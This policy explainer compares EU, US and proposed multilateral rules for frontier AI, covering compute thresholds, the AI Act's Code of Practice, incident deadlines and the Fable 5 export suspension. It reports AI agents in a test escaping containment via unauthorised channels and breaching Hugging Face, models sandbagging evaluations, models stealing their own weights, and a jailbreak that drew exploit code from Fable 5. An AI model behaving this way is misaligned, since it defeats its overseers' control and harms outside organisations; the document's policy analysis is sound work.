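# Common safety rules for frontier AI among allies with different laws

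## What the allies would have to agree on

A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model among the most capable of its time. Such models write software, answer advanced questions in biology and carry out long tasks on a computer with little supervision. Companies, most of them American or Chinese, build nearly all frontier models. Allied governments oversee these models in very different ways. The European Union regulates the most capable models under its AI Act. The United Kingdom has no comparable law and tests models by agreement with their developers. The United States turned against federal regulation in 2025, then added voluntary federal schemes in 2026 while individual states passed their own laws.

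Allies would have to deal with these differences in a shared frontier project, in which several governments, with or without companies, would build frontier models together. The usual argument for such a project is scale. Brookings' *Middle power AI agency* (2026) starts from the premise that no middle power, meaning a state of some weight that is not a superpower, can match American or Chinese AI capabilities alone. Canada's AI minister, Evan Solomon, called in October 2026 for coalitions of like-minded countries to build AI as well as govern it, according to Chatham House's *Can the UK drive middle power coordination on AI?* (2026). A second argument is about control of the technology. Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026), a research note labelled as work in progress, attributes most of the gains from a joint project to two things: a monopoly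 on developing the most advanced systems, which would let the developer slow down at dangerous moments, and limits on the leading country's ability to become a dictatorship. The note acknowledges that a joint project would also mean more bureaucracy and more parties from whom someone could steal the model.

### The harms that the rules aim at

Three dangers recur in nearly all the rules. The first is cyberattack, where a model finds flaws in software and writes the code to exploit them, so that someone with modest skills can break into a hospital network or a government database. The second is help with biological and chemical weapons, where a model guides someone through steps that used to require a trained specialist. The third is loss of human control, where an AI system acts in ways its operators did not authorise and cannot readily stop. This can happen even when no user intends harm.

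In the best-known case, Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets, disclosed on 16 July 2026 that it had contained an attack by an autonomous AI agent, a system that acts on computers without step-by-step instructions. It did not know whose agent it was. Five days later OpenAI announced that its models were responsible, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. OpenAI traced the break-in to cybersecurity tests of several models with reduced safeguards, and chiefly to a research model it used only internally. The models communicated through unauthorised channels, exploited weaknesses in shared infrastructure, gained internet access and entered other organisations' systems. OpenAI had missed several warning signs, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). Anthropic reported similar escapes,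 and METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, documented dozens more incidents across all the major AI companies, The Decoder reported.

In September, leaders of 21 countries and the European Commission called for mandatory testing of frontier AI, according to Stanciuc's *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call* (2026). In November, six governments and ten AI companies backed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security. BetaKit's *Government of Canada signs international declaration on AI safety and security* presents the rogue-agent attacks as background to the declaration.

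The model that did most of the damage in the July case was not on sale anywhere, so a rule that applies only when a developer puts a model on the market would have come too late. This matters for a shared project because the governments running it might keep its models in-house for months or permanently.

### Four instruments

Laws and company policies on frontier AI work mostly through four devices.

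Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, counted in FLOP (floating-point operations). The AI Act presumes that a model is among the most capable if its training compute exceeds 10^25 FLOP. Ten thousand chips, each performing 10^15 operations a second, would reach that threshold in a little under twelve days. Forethought's draft treaty for a joint project sets its threshold a hundred times higher, at 10^27 FLOP, which the same chips would take just over three years to reach. Compute appeals to rule-makers because a developer can estimate it before training starts, when nobody can yet test what the model will be able to do. But it is only a rough guide to capability, because better training methods get more out of the same number of operations. Forethought would therefore let the project revise the threshold over time.

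A capability evaluation tests what a model can do, usually something dangerous. In Axios' *Inside Europe's lessons on AI safety as U.S. rules loom*, Chris Canal, whose firm EquiStamp runs such tests and who has advised the EU and British governments, said researchers begin with historical data on a threat such as biological weapons, then measure how much AI adds to what a bad actor could do. A simple version would give two groups without laboratory training the same planning exercise, one with the model and the other with only a search engine, and compare the results. Allies disagree on who should do the testing. According to the same article, the EU stresses several independent checks, whereas the United States relies mainly on standards set inside companies or by the industry.

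A safety framework is a developer's written policy on which dangerous capabilities it tests for and what it does when it finds them. A company might promise to run the two-group exercise before each release and, if the group with the model does much better, to hold the model back until filters reliably block that kind of help. The framework's value depends on the commitment to act on the results, because without it a developer can test thoroughly and still release whatever it likes.

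An incident report tells an authority or the public that something has gone wrong. Examples are Hugging Face's disclosure of 16 July and OpenAI's technical report of 26 August on the same events. Hugging Face could not have identified its attacker during the five days between its disclosure and OpenAI's announcement. According to The Decoder, METR has since urged companies to log such incidents systematically and to let independent researchers investigate the most serious ones, or at least review the investigation. Chatham House notes that Britain is considering whether to legally require companies to report serious incidents.

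### Four ways to join up rules

*Aiming for AI Interoperability* (Faveri, Shank and colleagues, 2025) defines regulatory interoperability as intentional overlap and consistency between the rules of different places. It treats harmonization, overlap and interoperability as names for much the same aim, a simpler set of rules. That is precise enough for a company that sells in many countries. Governments that plan to build one model together need finer distinctions, because arrangements with these names can produce very different levels of safety.

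In a hypothetical project founded by three allies, the first ally requires developers to report a serious incident within 3 days, the second within 15 days, and the third does not require a report.

| Arrangement | What the partners agree | What the project must do |
|---|---|---|
| Identical rules | All three write the same deadline into law, say 7 days | Report within 7 days in every country |
| Common minimum | All three require a report within 15 days at the latest, and any of them may ask for it sooner | Report within 15 days, or within 3 where the first partner's law applies |
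| Mutual recognition | Each keeps its own rule but accepts compliance with another partner's rule in its place | Comply with one of the rules that the partners have agreed to accept |
| One partner's rules for all | The second and third partners adopt the first partner's rule | Report within 3 days in every country |

Identical rules are the simplest for the project but probably the hardest to get. The first partner has to relax a law it presumably passed for a reason, the third has to pass one it has so far done without, and all three have to agree again to any later change.

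A common minimum requires less of every partner, but its effect depends on how strict the partners make it. If the third partner refuses to go beyond its present law, the minimum will include no reporting duty. That would be the weakest common standard, meaning one no stricter than the least demanding partner already accepts. A common minimum can be much stricter than that if the other partners have something to offer in return. Gordon LaForge and Robert C. Orr have proposed one such inducement, aimed at companies. In their plan, which PYMNTS's *Middle Powers Can Lead on AI Safety* (2026) summarises, middle powers would open their combined markets only to AI developers that submit to testing before deployment and to independent audits. This would work as a common minimum so long as each country stayed free to require more.

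Mutual recognition works better for test results than for deadlines. If the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), the British government's testing body, had already examined a model for help with biological weapons, a regulator in Brussels could accept the finding without repeating the test. The partners would have to trust one another's laboratories but would not have to copy one another's laws. Recognition needs conditions, however. In the example, a project that could choose any partner's rule would choose the third partner's and report nothing. Faveri and colleagues call this regulatory venue shopping, and they list preventing it among the reasons to make rules consistent.

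The partners can avoid most of the bargaining by applying one partner's rules to all. The obvious candidate is the host state, the country where the project operates, since its courts and inspectors are already there. But the other partners would then depend on a legislature in which they have no vote. If the host repeals its law, the project's safety rules lapse too, unless the founding agreement has fixed them separately.

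Partners can also mix these arrangements. They might recognise each other's test results, agree a common minimum for incident reports and leave the physical security of the data centres to the host state. The common rules for a frontier project could therefore be strict in some areas and minimal in others.

### Three forms a shared project could take

As of early December 2026, no group of allied governments is jointly building frontier models. Proposals exist for three kinds of project, and each has a real counterpart that shows how far governments have got.

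The first is a US-led partnership of states and companies. Forethought calls its version "Intelsat for AGI", after the international organisation that set up a shared system of communications satellites from the 1960s. AGI, artificial general intelligence, here means AI that can do essentially all economically useful work more cheaply than people can. The nine founding countries would be the United States, the United Kingdom, Canada, Australia, New Zealand, the Netherlands, Germany, Japan and South Korea. They would hire one or more existing AI companies to develop the AI. Half of the data centres would be in the United States, which would also hold a majority of the votes. Germany and the Netherlands belong to the European Union, so even a US-led project would have members subject to the EU's AI Act.

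The closest existing arrangement is Pax Silica, a 2025 American initiative to secure the supplies that AI depends on. Ten of its members, including Australia, India, Japan, South Korea and the United Kingdom, signed the San Francisco Declaration on 15 November 2026. According to News' *US, 9 partners sign agreement to secure AI supply chains* (2026), they agreed to protect sensitive technologies and critical infrastructure, and to set up working groups on innovation policy, AI adoption, supply chains and security. The State Department's announcement, quoted in The National's *UAE signs San Francisco Declaration for safeguarding sensitive AI technology* (2026), describes foundations on which partner nations can "innovate, invest, and grow". The partners have agreed to protect the inputs to AI together, which falls well short of training a model together.

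A second design is an international organisation with its own laboratory and staff. The usual model is CERN, the physics centre near Geneva that its member states jointly fund and govern. Politicians have used the name loosely. The president of the European Commission described a funding scheme for four AI "gigafactories", very large computing centres for training models, as "akin to a CERN for AI", EUbusiness reported. Scientists and companies would use those centres to build their own models, so the scheme would provide computing power but no common laboratory. CERN itself agreed in October 2026 to develop a model called Flare with the French company Mistral. CNA's *CERN and Mistral partner to build Flare* describes a tool for physicists that is trained on billions of simulated particle collisions instead of text and has little resemblance to a general-purpose model.

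The remaining possibility is a consortium without the United States. Forethought mentions an "Airbus for AGI", named after the aircraft maker that European governments backed, mainly as a threat that other democracies could use to win better terms from Washington. Some European governments have since gone a little further than a threat. On 2 December 2026, Finland, France, Germany, Italy, Luxembourg, the Netherlands, Poland and the European Commission launched the European Future AI Initiative (EFAI), which the French presidency (Élysée) announced in *L'Europe lance EFAI* (2026). Telecompaper's *EU countries team up with private sector on AI frontier research lab* describes it as a joint laboratory for frontier models.

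The details in Libnanews' *Intelligence artificielle : sept pays européens lancent le laboratoire EFAI* suggest a more exploratory project. The laboratory is to be a non-profit company owned by a consortium of the participating states, and it should start work in the second quarter of 2027. Its planned subjects include models of the physical world, learning methods and simulation. The founders have yet to choose the managers, who will decide the first programmes. The French presidency puts first-phase resources at more than €1 billion. Private partners account for €800 million of initial commitments over five years, partly in computing time and engineering help.

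The seven states are considering contributing 100 million processor-hours a year for five years, equivalent to about 11,400 chips running day and night. At the speed assumed earlier, a year's allowance comes to 3.6 × 10^26 operations, thirty-six times the AI Act's threshold and roughly a third of Forethought's. A single model would reach that total only if the laboratory spent the whole allowance on it, but the laboratory plans to divide the time among projects. Libnanews adds that much depends on which machines the states offer and on whether they can group enough of them for the most demanding experiments.

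Being a non-profit may affect safety as well as finances. The Centre for Future Generations, a Brussels think tank, commented on a planned European initiative of this type and argued that the structure shields researchers from the commercial pressure to "release or perish". That is plausible for a laboratory that relies on public computing time, but EFAI's founders also hope to create companies from its results and have not yet decided on what terms it will publish its models.

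EFAI is also the easy case for common rules, because all seven founding states are already subject to the AI Act and have little to harmonise among themselves. Agreement would be harder if a state outside the Union, such as Canada or the United Kingdom, joined, or if the laboratory came to depend on computing centres abroad. Even now the project is only partly "without the United States", because the American chipmaker AMD is one of its founding partners.

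The partners in any project of mixed membership would still have to agree on which rules bind it. These could be the rules of the host state, those of the countries that use its models, those that already apply to the companies it hires, or terms that the partners write into its founding agreement. They would also have to agree on how strict the rules should be, which could be hard if the government that wants the least regulation also provides chips, money or companies that the others cannot do without.

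## European Union law: the AI Act and the Code of Practice

The AI Act of 2024, which EFAI's seven founding states share, covers many kinds of AI, and national authorities enforce much of it. But the European Commission, the Union's executive, directly supervises the developers of general-purpose models through its AI Office. The Act sets out these developers' duties in a few paragraphs. Most of the practical detail is in the Code of Practice, a voluntary document published in July 2025 that developers can follow to show that they meet those duties.

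### Two tiers of models

The lower tier covers every general-purpose model. According to the law firm Steptoe, the Commission's indicator for such a model is training compute above 10^23 FLOP and the ability to generate language, or images or video from text. Ten thousand chips of the kind assumed earlier would pass that threshold in under three hours. Freshfields, another law firm, stresses that the figure is only indicative. A model below the threshold can still count if it handles a broad range of tasks well, and a model that only transcribes speech is excluded however much compute it used. According to The Stack, the research group Epoch AI had identified at least 201 models above the threshold and another 126 that might be when the Commission published its guidelines in July 2025. The European Commission's *General-purpose AI obligations under the AI Act* lists the developers' obligations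 as technical documentation, a copyright policy and a public summary of the training content.

The upper tier is for models with systemic risk, the Act's term for large-scale dangers that are specific to the most advanced models and can spread through the many products built on them. A model enters this tier if its capabilities match or exceed those of the most advanced models. The Act presumes this of any model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP. The Commission can also designate a model on its own initiative or after a warning from a panel of independent scientists.

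The 10^25 compute threshold is becoming outdated. The experts who led the drafting of the Code's safety chapter expected only about 5 to 15 companies to fall under these duties. In a statement that the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter* reproduces, they cited estimates that hundreds of models would pass the threshold within a few years. They urged the Commission to raise it, consider measures other than compute, or give developers a quick way to contest the presumption. A higher threshold would exempt many ordinary commercial models from these duties, but it would probably not affect a shared project, which would aim to build models near the frontier.

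*Article 52* of the AI Act requires a developer to notify the European Commission within two weeks of meeting the compute threshold or learning that it will. The developer can argue in the same notification that its model poses no systemic risk despite its size. If it fails to notify, the Commission can still designate the model as posing systemic risk.

*Article 55* adds four duties. The developer must evaluate the model, including by deliberately trying to make it misbehave (adversarial testing); assess and reduce systemic risks; report serious incidents; and protect the model and the hardware it runs on against cyberattack. These duties have applied since 2 August 2025, but developers of models released before then have until 2 August 2027 to comply, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice*.

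A developer can show compliance by following the Code or a recognised European technical standard. Under *Article 55*, a developer that does neither must demonstrate another adequate method of compliance for the Commission to assess. The Code is therefore voluntary in a limited sense, because a company that declines to sign still has all the legal duties and must work out its own proof. Signing gives no immunity either, because following the Code is not conclusive evidence of compliance.

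### One model under the Code

The *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) sets out ten safety and security commitments for developers in the upper tier. The Commission appointed independent experts to write it, and they took comments from companies, civil society and other specialists over nine months. The example of an invented model, Heron, shows when the main documents are due.

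On 1 February 2027, Heron's developer, which has signed the Code, approves a training run of 4 × 10^25 FLOP. It knows from that day that the model will cross the threshold, so it must notify the Commission by 15 February, two weeks before training starts on 1 March.

The company must next approve a Safety and Security Framework, the Code's version of a safety framework, within four weeks of notifying. If it used the whole notification period, that deadline is 15 March. It must then give the AI Office an unredacted copy within five business days. The Framework explains how the company will judge whether a risk is acceptable, which protections it would add as the model becomes more dangerous, who is responsible for each task, and when the company expects to reach the next level of danger. METR (2025) has published a free template, drawn mainly from the Code, with a section for each of the main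 topics.

The Framework also sets when the company will run quick tests before the full assessment. Heron's developer chooses to run them every 10^25 operations, so it tests the unfinished model three times before the training run ends. It could have chosen calendar dates or stages of development instead. These early tests would also cover models used only internally, like the main one in the Hugging Face break-in.

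Training ends in May, and the company plans to release Heron on 1 September. It must first carry out a full risk assessment, which begins with identifying the risks. Samwald and colleagues make four of them compulsory:

- help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons
- loss of human control
- large-scale cyberattack
- harmful manipulation of large populations or of people who take high-stakes decisions

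The company must also look for other systemic risks, such as risks to public health or fundamental rights. It writes scenarios for each risk. In one of Heron's scenarios, a small criminal group uses the model to shut down a regional hospital's computers.

In the analysis, the company estimates how likely and how harmful each scenario is. To do this, it collects background information such as past incidents, tests the model, and traces the steps from a capability to the harm. For the hospital attack, it might put the chance at 1% to 3% a year and the damage at €50 million to €200 million, so the expected damage would be €0.5 million to €6 million a year. A developer may also rate the risk "moderate", which is easier to write but much harder for an outsider to check.

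Tests can understate a model's abilities. The Code therefore requires testers to draw out those abilities at least as skilfully as the criminals in the scenario could, and to guard against a model that deliberately performs badly when it detects a test. Testers should also have access to the version with the fewest safety filters. Samwald and colleagues consider at least 20 business days appropriate for most evaluations.

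In addition to its own staff, the company must use outside testers who do not depend on it financially or otherwise. It can do without them only if Heron is no more dangerous than a model that has already passed the process, or if it searches early and finds nobody qualified. In the second case, it has to allow for the added uncertainty. The Code's example of a proper search is a public call lasting 20 business days. If the call and the testing that followed each took that long, the company would have to open the call by 7 July.

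The company then decides whether the risks are acceptable. If they are not, it may not proceed and must hold the model back or restrict access, add protections and repeat the assessment. If the outside testers got Heron to plan most of the hospital attack, the company could train the model to refuse such requests, filter its answers and limit its strongest hacking functions to vetted security firms. The new tests would have to include attempts to get past these protections.

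Other protections are meant to prevent the model's theft or escape. Developers choose which attackers to defend against, but they must at least cover insiders, including the model itself, and outside groups roughly equal to ten experienced professionals with several months and up to €1 million to spend. They must also prepare for any other attackers they expect. The Code does not name foreign intelligence services, but a project owned by several governments would surely have to expect them.

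The company must give the AI Office access to its Safety and Security Model Report by release day, 1 September. The report contains the company's justification for its decision to proceed, the conditions under which that justification would fail, all relevant test results with at least five random samples from each evaluation, and the outside evaluators' reports where available. A company acting in good faith may deliver the full report up to 15 business days late (22 September for Heron) if it promptly sends an interim version with its reasons for proceeding.

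Two features of the Model Report would affect a shared project. The developer does not need the AI Office's approval before release, so the regulator may first read the full justification on the day the model becomes public. The developer may also black out passages of the report where national security law requires it. In a project with several governments, one partner's secrecy law could keep test results from the European regulator.

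The duties continue after release. If Heron remains among the company's most capable models, the company must normally update its report every six months, with the first update due by 1 March 2028. It must review its Framework within a year of release, and sooner if a serious incident casts doubt on the Framework. It must also give independent researchers free access to Heron so they can look for dangers that appear in use.

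The Code of Practice ties the Model Report to placing a model on the market. A project that followed the Code and kept its best model in-house would still have to write a Framework, run the lighter tests and report incidents, but the Code sets no date for its first Model Report.

### Deadlines after an incident

Incident reports can fall due at any time in a model's life, including during development. How quickly depends on the harm.

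| What the model helped to cause | First report due after the developer learns of its model's involvement |
|---|---|
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
| Serious cybersecurity breach, including a model copying itself out of secure storage | 5 days |
| Death of a person | 10 days |
| Serious harm to health, property or the environment, or a breach of fundamental rights rules | 15 days |

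Samwald and colleagues apply the same deadlines when the developer suspects, with reasonable likelihood, that its model was involved. The first report covers what happened, who was harmed, which model was involved and how the developer is responding. The developer must then send updates at least every four weeks until it has resolved the incident, and a final report analysing the causes within 60 days after that.

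Suppose Heron breaks out of a security test and enters another company's network, and its developer finds out on 10 June 2027. The first report is due by 15 June, even though Heron is still almost three months from release, and an update is due by 13 July. If the developer closes the case on 20 July, the final report is due by 18 September.

These deadlines start only when the developer learns, or has good reason to suspect, that its model took part, so a company that monitors its agents badly may not owe a report until much later. ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026) reports that Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for technological sovereignty, described this problem to journalists in November 2026. She said that companies had filed incident reports but sometimes did not know what their agents were doing, and that the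 Commission had learned of some cases from the press. Allies who copied the deadlines would need to add a duty to monitor and log what agents do. The Code requires signatories to keep track of relevant information but lets them choose most of the methods.

### Who decides how much risk is acceptable

The Code prescribes in detail how a developer decides what risk is acceptable, but lets the developer set the limit. For each of the four compulsory risks, the developer defines its own tiers of danger. The tiers must be measurable and based on what the model can do, and the model must not yet have reached at least one of them. The developer explains which tiers it considers acceptable and adds a safety margin for errors in testing.

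Two developers could follow these instructions and reach opposite decisions about the same model. For example, Heron might succeed in three out of ten simulated break-ins. Its developer treats five successes as too dangerous, subtracts one as a safety margin, and releases the model because three is below four. A more cautious company sets its limit at three, subtracts one, and withholds the model because three is above two. Both companies have measurable tiers and a margin, and may be able to justify them.

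Critics can fairly object that the Code lets a company that stands to profit from a release decide how much danger everyone else must accept. It also gives a cautious company a reason to loosen its limit when a competitor releases first. If allies adopted the Code as the common minimum for a shared project, they would share a procedure but not a limit on danger, and whichever partner or company ran the project would set that limit.

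The Code of Practice limits a developer's freedom to set its own criteria. The developer must write them into its Framework well before release and log any later change with the reasons for it, which makes the criteria harder to relax when a release is near. The Code also requires state-of-the-art risk assessment, so a company cannot rely on an old, easy test. The AI Office sees the developer's justification and can challenge it.

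In their statement on publication, the drafters referred to difficult trade-offs and legal constraints but did not answer the objection directly. They called the chapter the best framework of its kind in the world and offered it as a starting point for global standards. The Code's preamble contains a more specific defence, which is that methods for keeping advanced models safe are still developing, so developers should be free to use better ones as they appear, provided the results are at least as safe.

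This is a good argument for leaving the choice of tests open, but a weaker one for leaving the limit open. A regulator could let developers choose how to measure help with biological weapons and still set the maximum help allowed. Partners in a shared project could do the same by adopting the Code's procedure and writing their own limits into the founding agreement.

### What the Commission can do to a developer

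Developers had to meet their duties from August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them for the first year. In its answers to questions about the Code, the Commission promised that during that year it would treat signatories that had not yet carried out every commitment as acting in good faith. The lack of enforcement powers mattered in May 2026, when the Commission wanted access to two models with strong hacking abilities. OpenAI voluntarily offered access to GPT-5.5 Cyber. Anthropic held four or five meetings with officials about its Mythos model without agreeing on access, according to The Decoder's *The EU wants to regulate AI but needs OpenAI and Anthropic*. The British AISI, which has no AI law to enforce, was the only public body that had tested Mythos directly.

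That changed on 2 August 2026, when the Commission gained four main powers. The mildest is a request for information under Article 91 of the Act. Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* explains that each request must state its legal basis and purpose, set a deadline and warn of possible fines for wrong or incomplete answers. If the answers are insufficient, the Commission can evaluate the model under Article 92, and it can bring in independent experts for this. Digital Watch's *European Commission consultation closes on draft AI Act procedure rules* describes the Commission's mid-2026 consultation on detailed rules for choosing those experts.

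Under *Article 93* of the AI Act, the European Commission can request that a developer comply with its duties, reduce a risk that an evaluation has shown to be a serious concern, or restrict the model's sale, withdraw it or recall it. Before the Commission makes a request, the AI Office may open talks in which the developer can offer commitments. Losing the European market could well cost a company that depends on sales there more than a fine, but it would have little effect on a government project that sells nothing.

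*Article 101*, in the European Commission's edition of the AI Act, allows fines of up to 3% of a company's worldwide turnover in the previous year or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Commission must find that the developer broke the rules intentionally or through negligence. Grounds for a fine include ignoring a request for information, giving misleading answers, refusing access for an evaluation and failing to carry out a measure under Article 93. The Commission takes commitments under the Code into account when it sets the amount. The developer has a right to respond to preliminary findings, and the Court of Justice can cancel, reduce or increase the fine.

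A company with a turnover of €20 billion could therefore face a fine of €600 million. If turnover is below €500 million, 3% is less than €15 million, so the fixed sum is the maximum. If the Act reached a non-profit laboratory without commercial income, such as EFAI, the maximum would probably be €15 million, about 1.5% of the more than €1 billion announced for its first phase. The partners could pay that without much difficulty. If they wanted stronger penalties for breaking the safety rules, they would have to agree on others, such as stopping a partner's payments or its access to the computing centre.

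### How the Commission has used its powers

In late August 2026, less than a month after its powers began, the AI Office sent its first formal requests. Mondaq describes two sets. One, on safety, went to developers of some of the most advanced models, whom the Commission did not name. It covered security, testing by outside evaluators and monitoring after release. The other went to more than 30 companies that had neither published summaries of their training content nor taken part in informal talks with the office.

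By October, officials were reading the replies. Arab 48's *قانون الذكاء الاصطناعي الأوروبي يدخل اختبار الإنفاذ العملي* (2026) links the figure of more than 30 companies to safety measures, but Mondaq's breakdown is more detailed, so the figure probably refers to the copyright requests. Arab 48 also reports that Chinese developers were among those contacted, and that a request does not mean the Commission has found a violation.

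After the summer's escapes, the AI Office sent further questions to OpenAI and Anthropic on 6 November, ECO reports. Virkkunen said that the companies had reported incidents as the Act requires, but that the Commission still lacked an overall picture. Although it has the most formal powers of any regulator, the Commission still had to ask how many incidents there had been, which of them had happened in Europe and which models were involved, nearly four months after Hugging Face disclosed the attack on its systems.

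A shortage of staff may be part of the difficulty. In 2025 the drafters of the safety chapter warned that the AI Office had excellent people but too few of them, and that urgent deadlines left nobody free to follow developments at the frontier. They recommended 100 staff for its AI safety unit and 200 in total for work on the Act. They cited the British AISI as the model for recruitment because it pays technical staff well above normal government rates and seeks out candidates in California. Verdict's *EC begins enforcement of AI Act transparency rules* reports that the office now has a supporting scientific panel of 60 independent experts and a channel for whistleblowers, which the drafters had also recommended.

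The Commission's record up to early November 2026 consists of questions to companies. The Commission can get answers from American developers, but it is not yet known whether it would restrict a powerful model if the model's maker or an allied government objected. Virkkunen described requests for information as the normal first step and said that formal investigations were possible. She added that several American states were already investigating.

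## United States rules: federal deregulation, voluntary schemes and state laws

Congress has passed no comprehensive AI law (Slaughter and May, *Frontier AI And Federal Cybersecurity Oversight*, 2026), so the binding safety duties on frontier developers come from state legislatures. The federal government relies mostly on voluntary schemes, but in June 2026 its use of export law took one of the most capable models offline for almost three weeks.

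### What changed in 2025

President Biden's Executive Order 14110 of October 2023 required companies to tell the Commerce Department when they were training a model using more than 10^26 FLOP, ten times the AI Act's threshold, and to share the results of their safety tests. Donald Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, the day he returned to office, ending the requirement.

In June 2025, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick turned the US AI Safety Institute into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). He argued that national security had too often been a pretext for censorship and regulation. CAISI still tests models for dangerous capabilities by agreement with their developers. Taft's *President Trump Signs Executive Order Seeking Government Review of AI Models* lists OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, xAI and Microsoft among the companies that have submitted models to it.

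The administration's AI Action Plan followed in July. It put no new duties on developers, and AGORA's archived copy, *2025 AI Action Plan* (2025), classes it as applying mainly to government. The plan told agencies to remove rules that hinder AI and to consider a state's AI laws when awarding discretionary funds. It also asked CAISI to evaluate frontier models for national security risks.

In December 2025, the president issued Executive Order 14365, which directed the attorney general to form a task force whose "sole responsibility" is to challenge state AI laws, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026). The order also made states with "onerous" AI laws ineligible for part of the funding from a federal broadband programme. In July 2025, the Senate had voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws from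 a budget bill, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). A president can direct federal lawyers and some federal grants but cannot repeal state statutes, so the state laws stayed in force.

The administration presents these policies as protecting the US lead in AI. An order Trump signed in June 2026 states that the country is ahead partly "because we refuse to stifle this innovation with overly burdensome regulation". The Commerce Department used similar language in May 2025 when it announced that it would rescind Biden-era export controls on AI. The White House also wants Congress to replace many different state rules with a "minimally burdensome national standard". These are objections to cost and delay. They do not rule out tests that companies agree to or action on national security grounds, and the administration turned to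 both in 2026.

### Executive Order 14409

The order of 2 June 2026 is the main federal text on testing before release (Federal Register, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, 2026). It gave the Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the federal cybersecurity agency CISA 60 days, until 1 August, to design a test and a procedure.

The test is a classified benchmark of a model's hacking abilities. After consulting other officials, the NSA's director decides whether a model is capable enough to count as a "covered frontier model". Any developer that wants to take part can ask whether a model under development meets the threshold, give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days, and work with officials to choose trusted partners, such as operators of critical infrastructure, who will get the model early.

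The order's 30-day period comes before the developer shares the model with those trusted partners, which may be well before the public gets it. Summaries of the order often describe the period instead as a review before release. If Heron's developer planned to give the model to a group of banks and power companies on 1 August 2027 and to the public on 1 September, the government's window would open on 2 July at the earliest.

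The order prescribes no automatic consequence for a bad test result. It sets no limit on acceptable danger, and its testing section may not be read as authorizing mandatory licensing or preclearance of new models. Trump was due to sign a broader draft on 21 May but postponed it, reportedly after calls from his former AI czar David Sacks and industry leaders (Mitchell, 2026, *Trump Signs Scaled-Back Executive Order on Preventing AI Cyber Threats*). According to Slaughter and May, the review window shrank from 90 days to 30 to meet industry's concerns.

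Ropes & Gray's *Trump's AI Cybersecurity Order* (2026) describes the order as formally voluntary but stresses the institutions it creates, including the NSA's benchmarks and the government-managed review window. Those institutions would make it easier for Congress to make the scheme mandatory later, because the test and the staff would already exist.

Allies would find the scheme hard to adopt as a common standard. It covers only cyberattacks, so a model would not become a covered model just because it could help someone make a biological weapon. The threshold is also secret, so an allied government could not copy or check it. The order provides for sharing assessments with developers and researchers but does not mention other governments.

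### The suspension of Fable 5

Ten days after the president signed that order, his government required a licence for two models.

Anthropic had released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on 9 June. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that both use the same underlying model. Fable 5, for the general public, had strong filters against hacking requests. Mythos 5 had fewer, and Anthropic gave it only to selected partners for cyber defence. On 12 June Lutnick signed a letter requiring Anthropic to obtain a licence before giving any foreign person access to either model, according to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). The requirement applied worldwide and covered Anthropic's own foreign employees in the United States. Anthropic could not reliably check users' nationality in real time, so it complied by switching both models off for everyone.

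The government's concern was a jailbreak, a way of wording requests that gets past a model's safeguards. Researchers at Amazon had got Fable 5 to identify several software vulnerabilities and to write code showing how to exploit one of them. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic objected that the flaws were minor and that other public models could find them too. It later reported that every model it tested, including some much weaker ones, could write the same demonstration. Anthropic had an obvious interest in this finding because it wanted its product back, but it named the models, so people with access to the Amazon report could repeat the comparison. By Anthropic's account, the letter gave no details of the government's concern. The Next Web's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return* mentions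 a possible fear that a China-linked group could reach Mythos through the jailbreak, but it relies on anonymous sources for this.

Lutnick used an "is-informed" letter, a private notice that a company needs a licence for particular exports. Commerce has often sent such letters about chip exports to China, but never one this broad, according to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* (2026). Mayer Brown identifies two legal grounds in the letter:

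- Section 4817(b)(1) of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, which lets Commerce set interim controls on emerging or foundational technologies essential to national security.
- Section 744.22(b) of the Export Administration Regulations, which lets it require a licence when there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach military intelligence services in countries such as China and Russia.

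Both uses were new, and both are open to challenge. If the letter controls the models themselves, it was the first time Commerce had treated a model, as distinct from its source code or its weights (the numbers that training produces), as controlled technology. Commerce had also told industry in three advisory opinions, from 2009, 2011 and 2014, that remote use of software is not an export. A bill in Congress would give Commerce power over remote access, which suggests that its sponsors think the department lacks that power now. The rule on military intelligence is tied to particular countries, but the letter covered every foreign person, including citizens of close allies.

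Legion LegalTech, a customer with employees in Canada, sued, arguing that the directive exceeded the government's powers. The company dropped the case once access returned, according to Spencer Fane's *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360*, so the suit did not settle the legal question.

On 26 June a second letter exempted certain trusted partners, and Anthropic's own foreign staff, from the licence requirement for Mythos 5. Commerce lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, after 18 days, and Fable 5 returned to users worldwide on 1 July. Slaughter and May write that restrictions on Mythos remained for organisations outside the United States. This is consistent with Anthropic's announcement that it was still working with the government to extend access to its international partners.

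Anthropic made concessions in return for the lifting of the controls. The Next Web reports that Lutnick's letter lifting them referred to commitments to detect and address security risks, help develop standards for future models and report malicious activity. Anthropic also trained a new filter that, by its own account, blocks the Amazon technique in more than 99% of cases but also stops more harmless coding requests. It promised designated government partners earlier access to future models and their safeguards, with its technical staff available during the tests. Executive Order 14409 invites companies to offer such access voluntarily, whereas Anthropic offered it after losing its newest models to a licence requirement.

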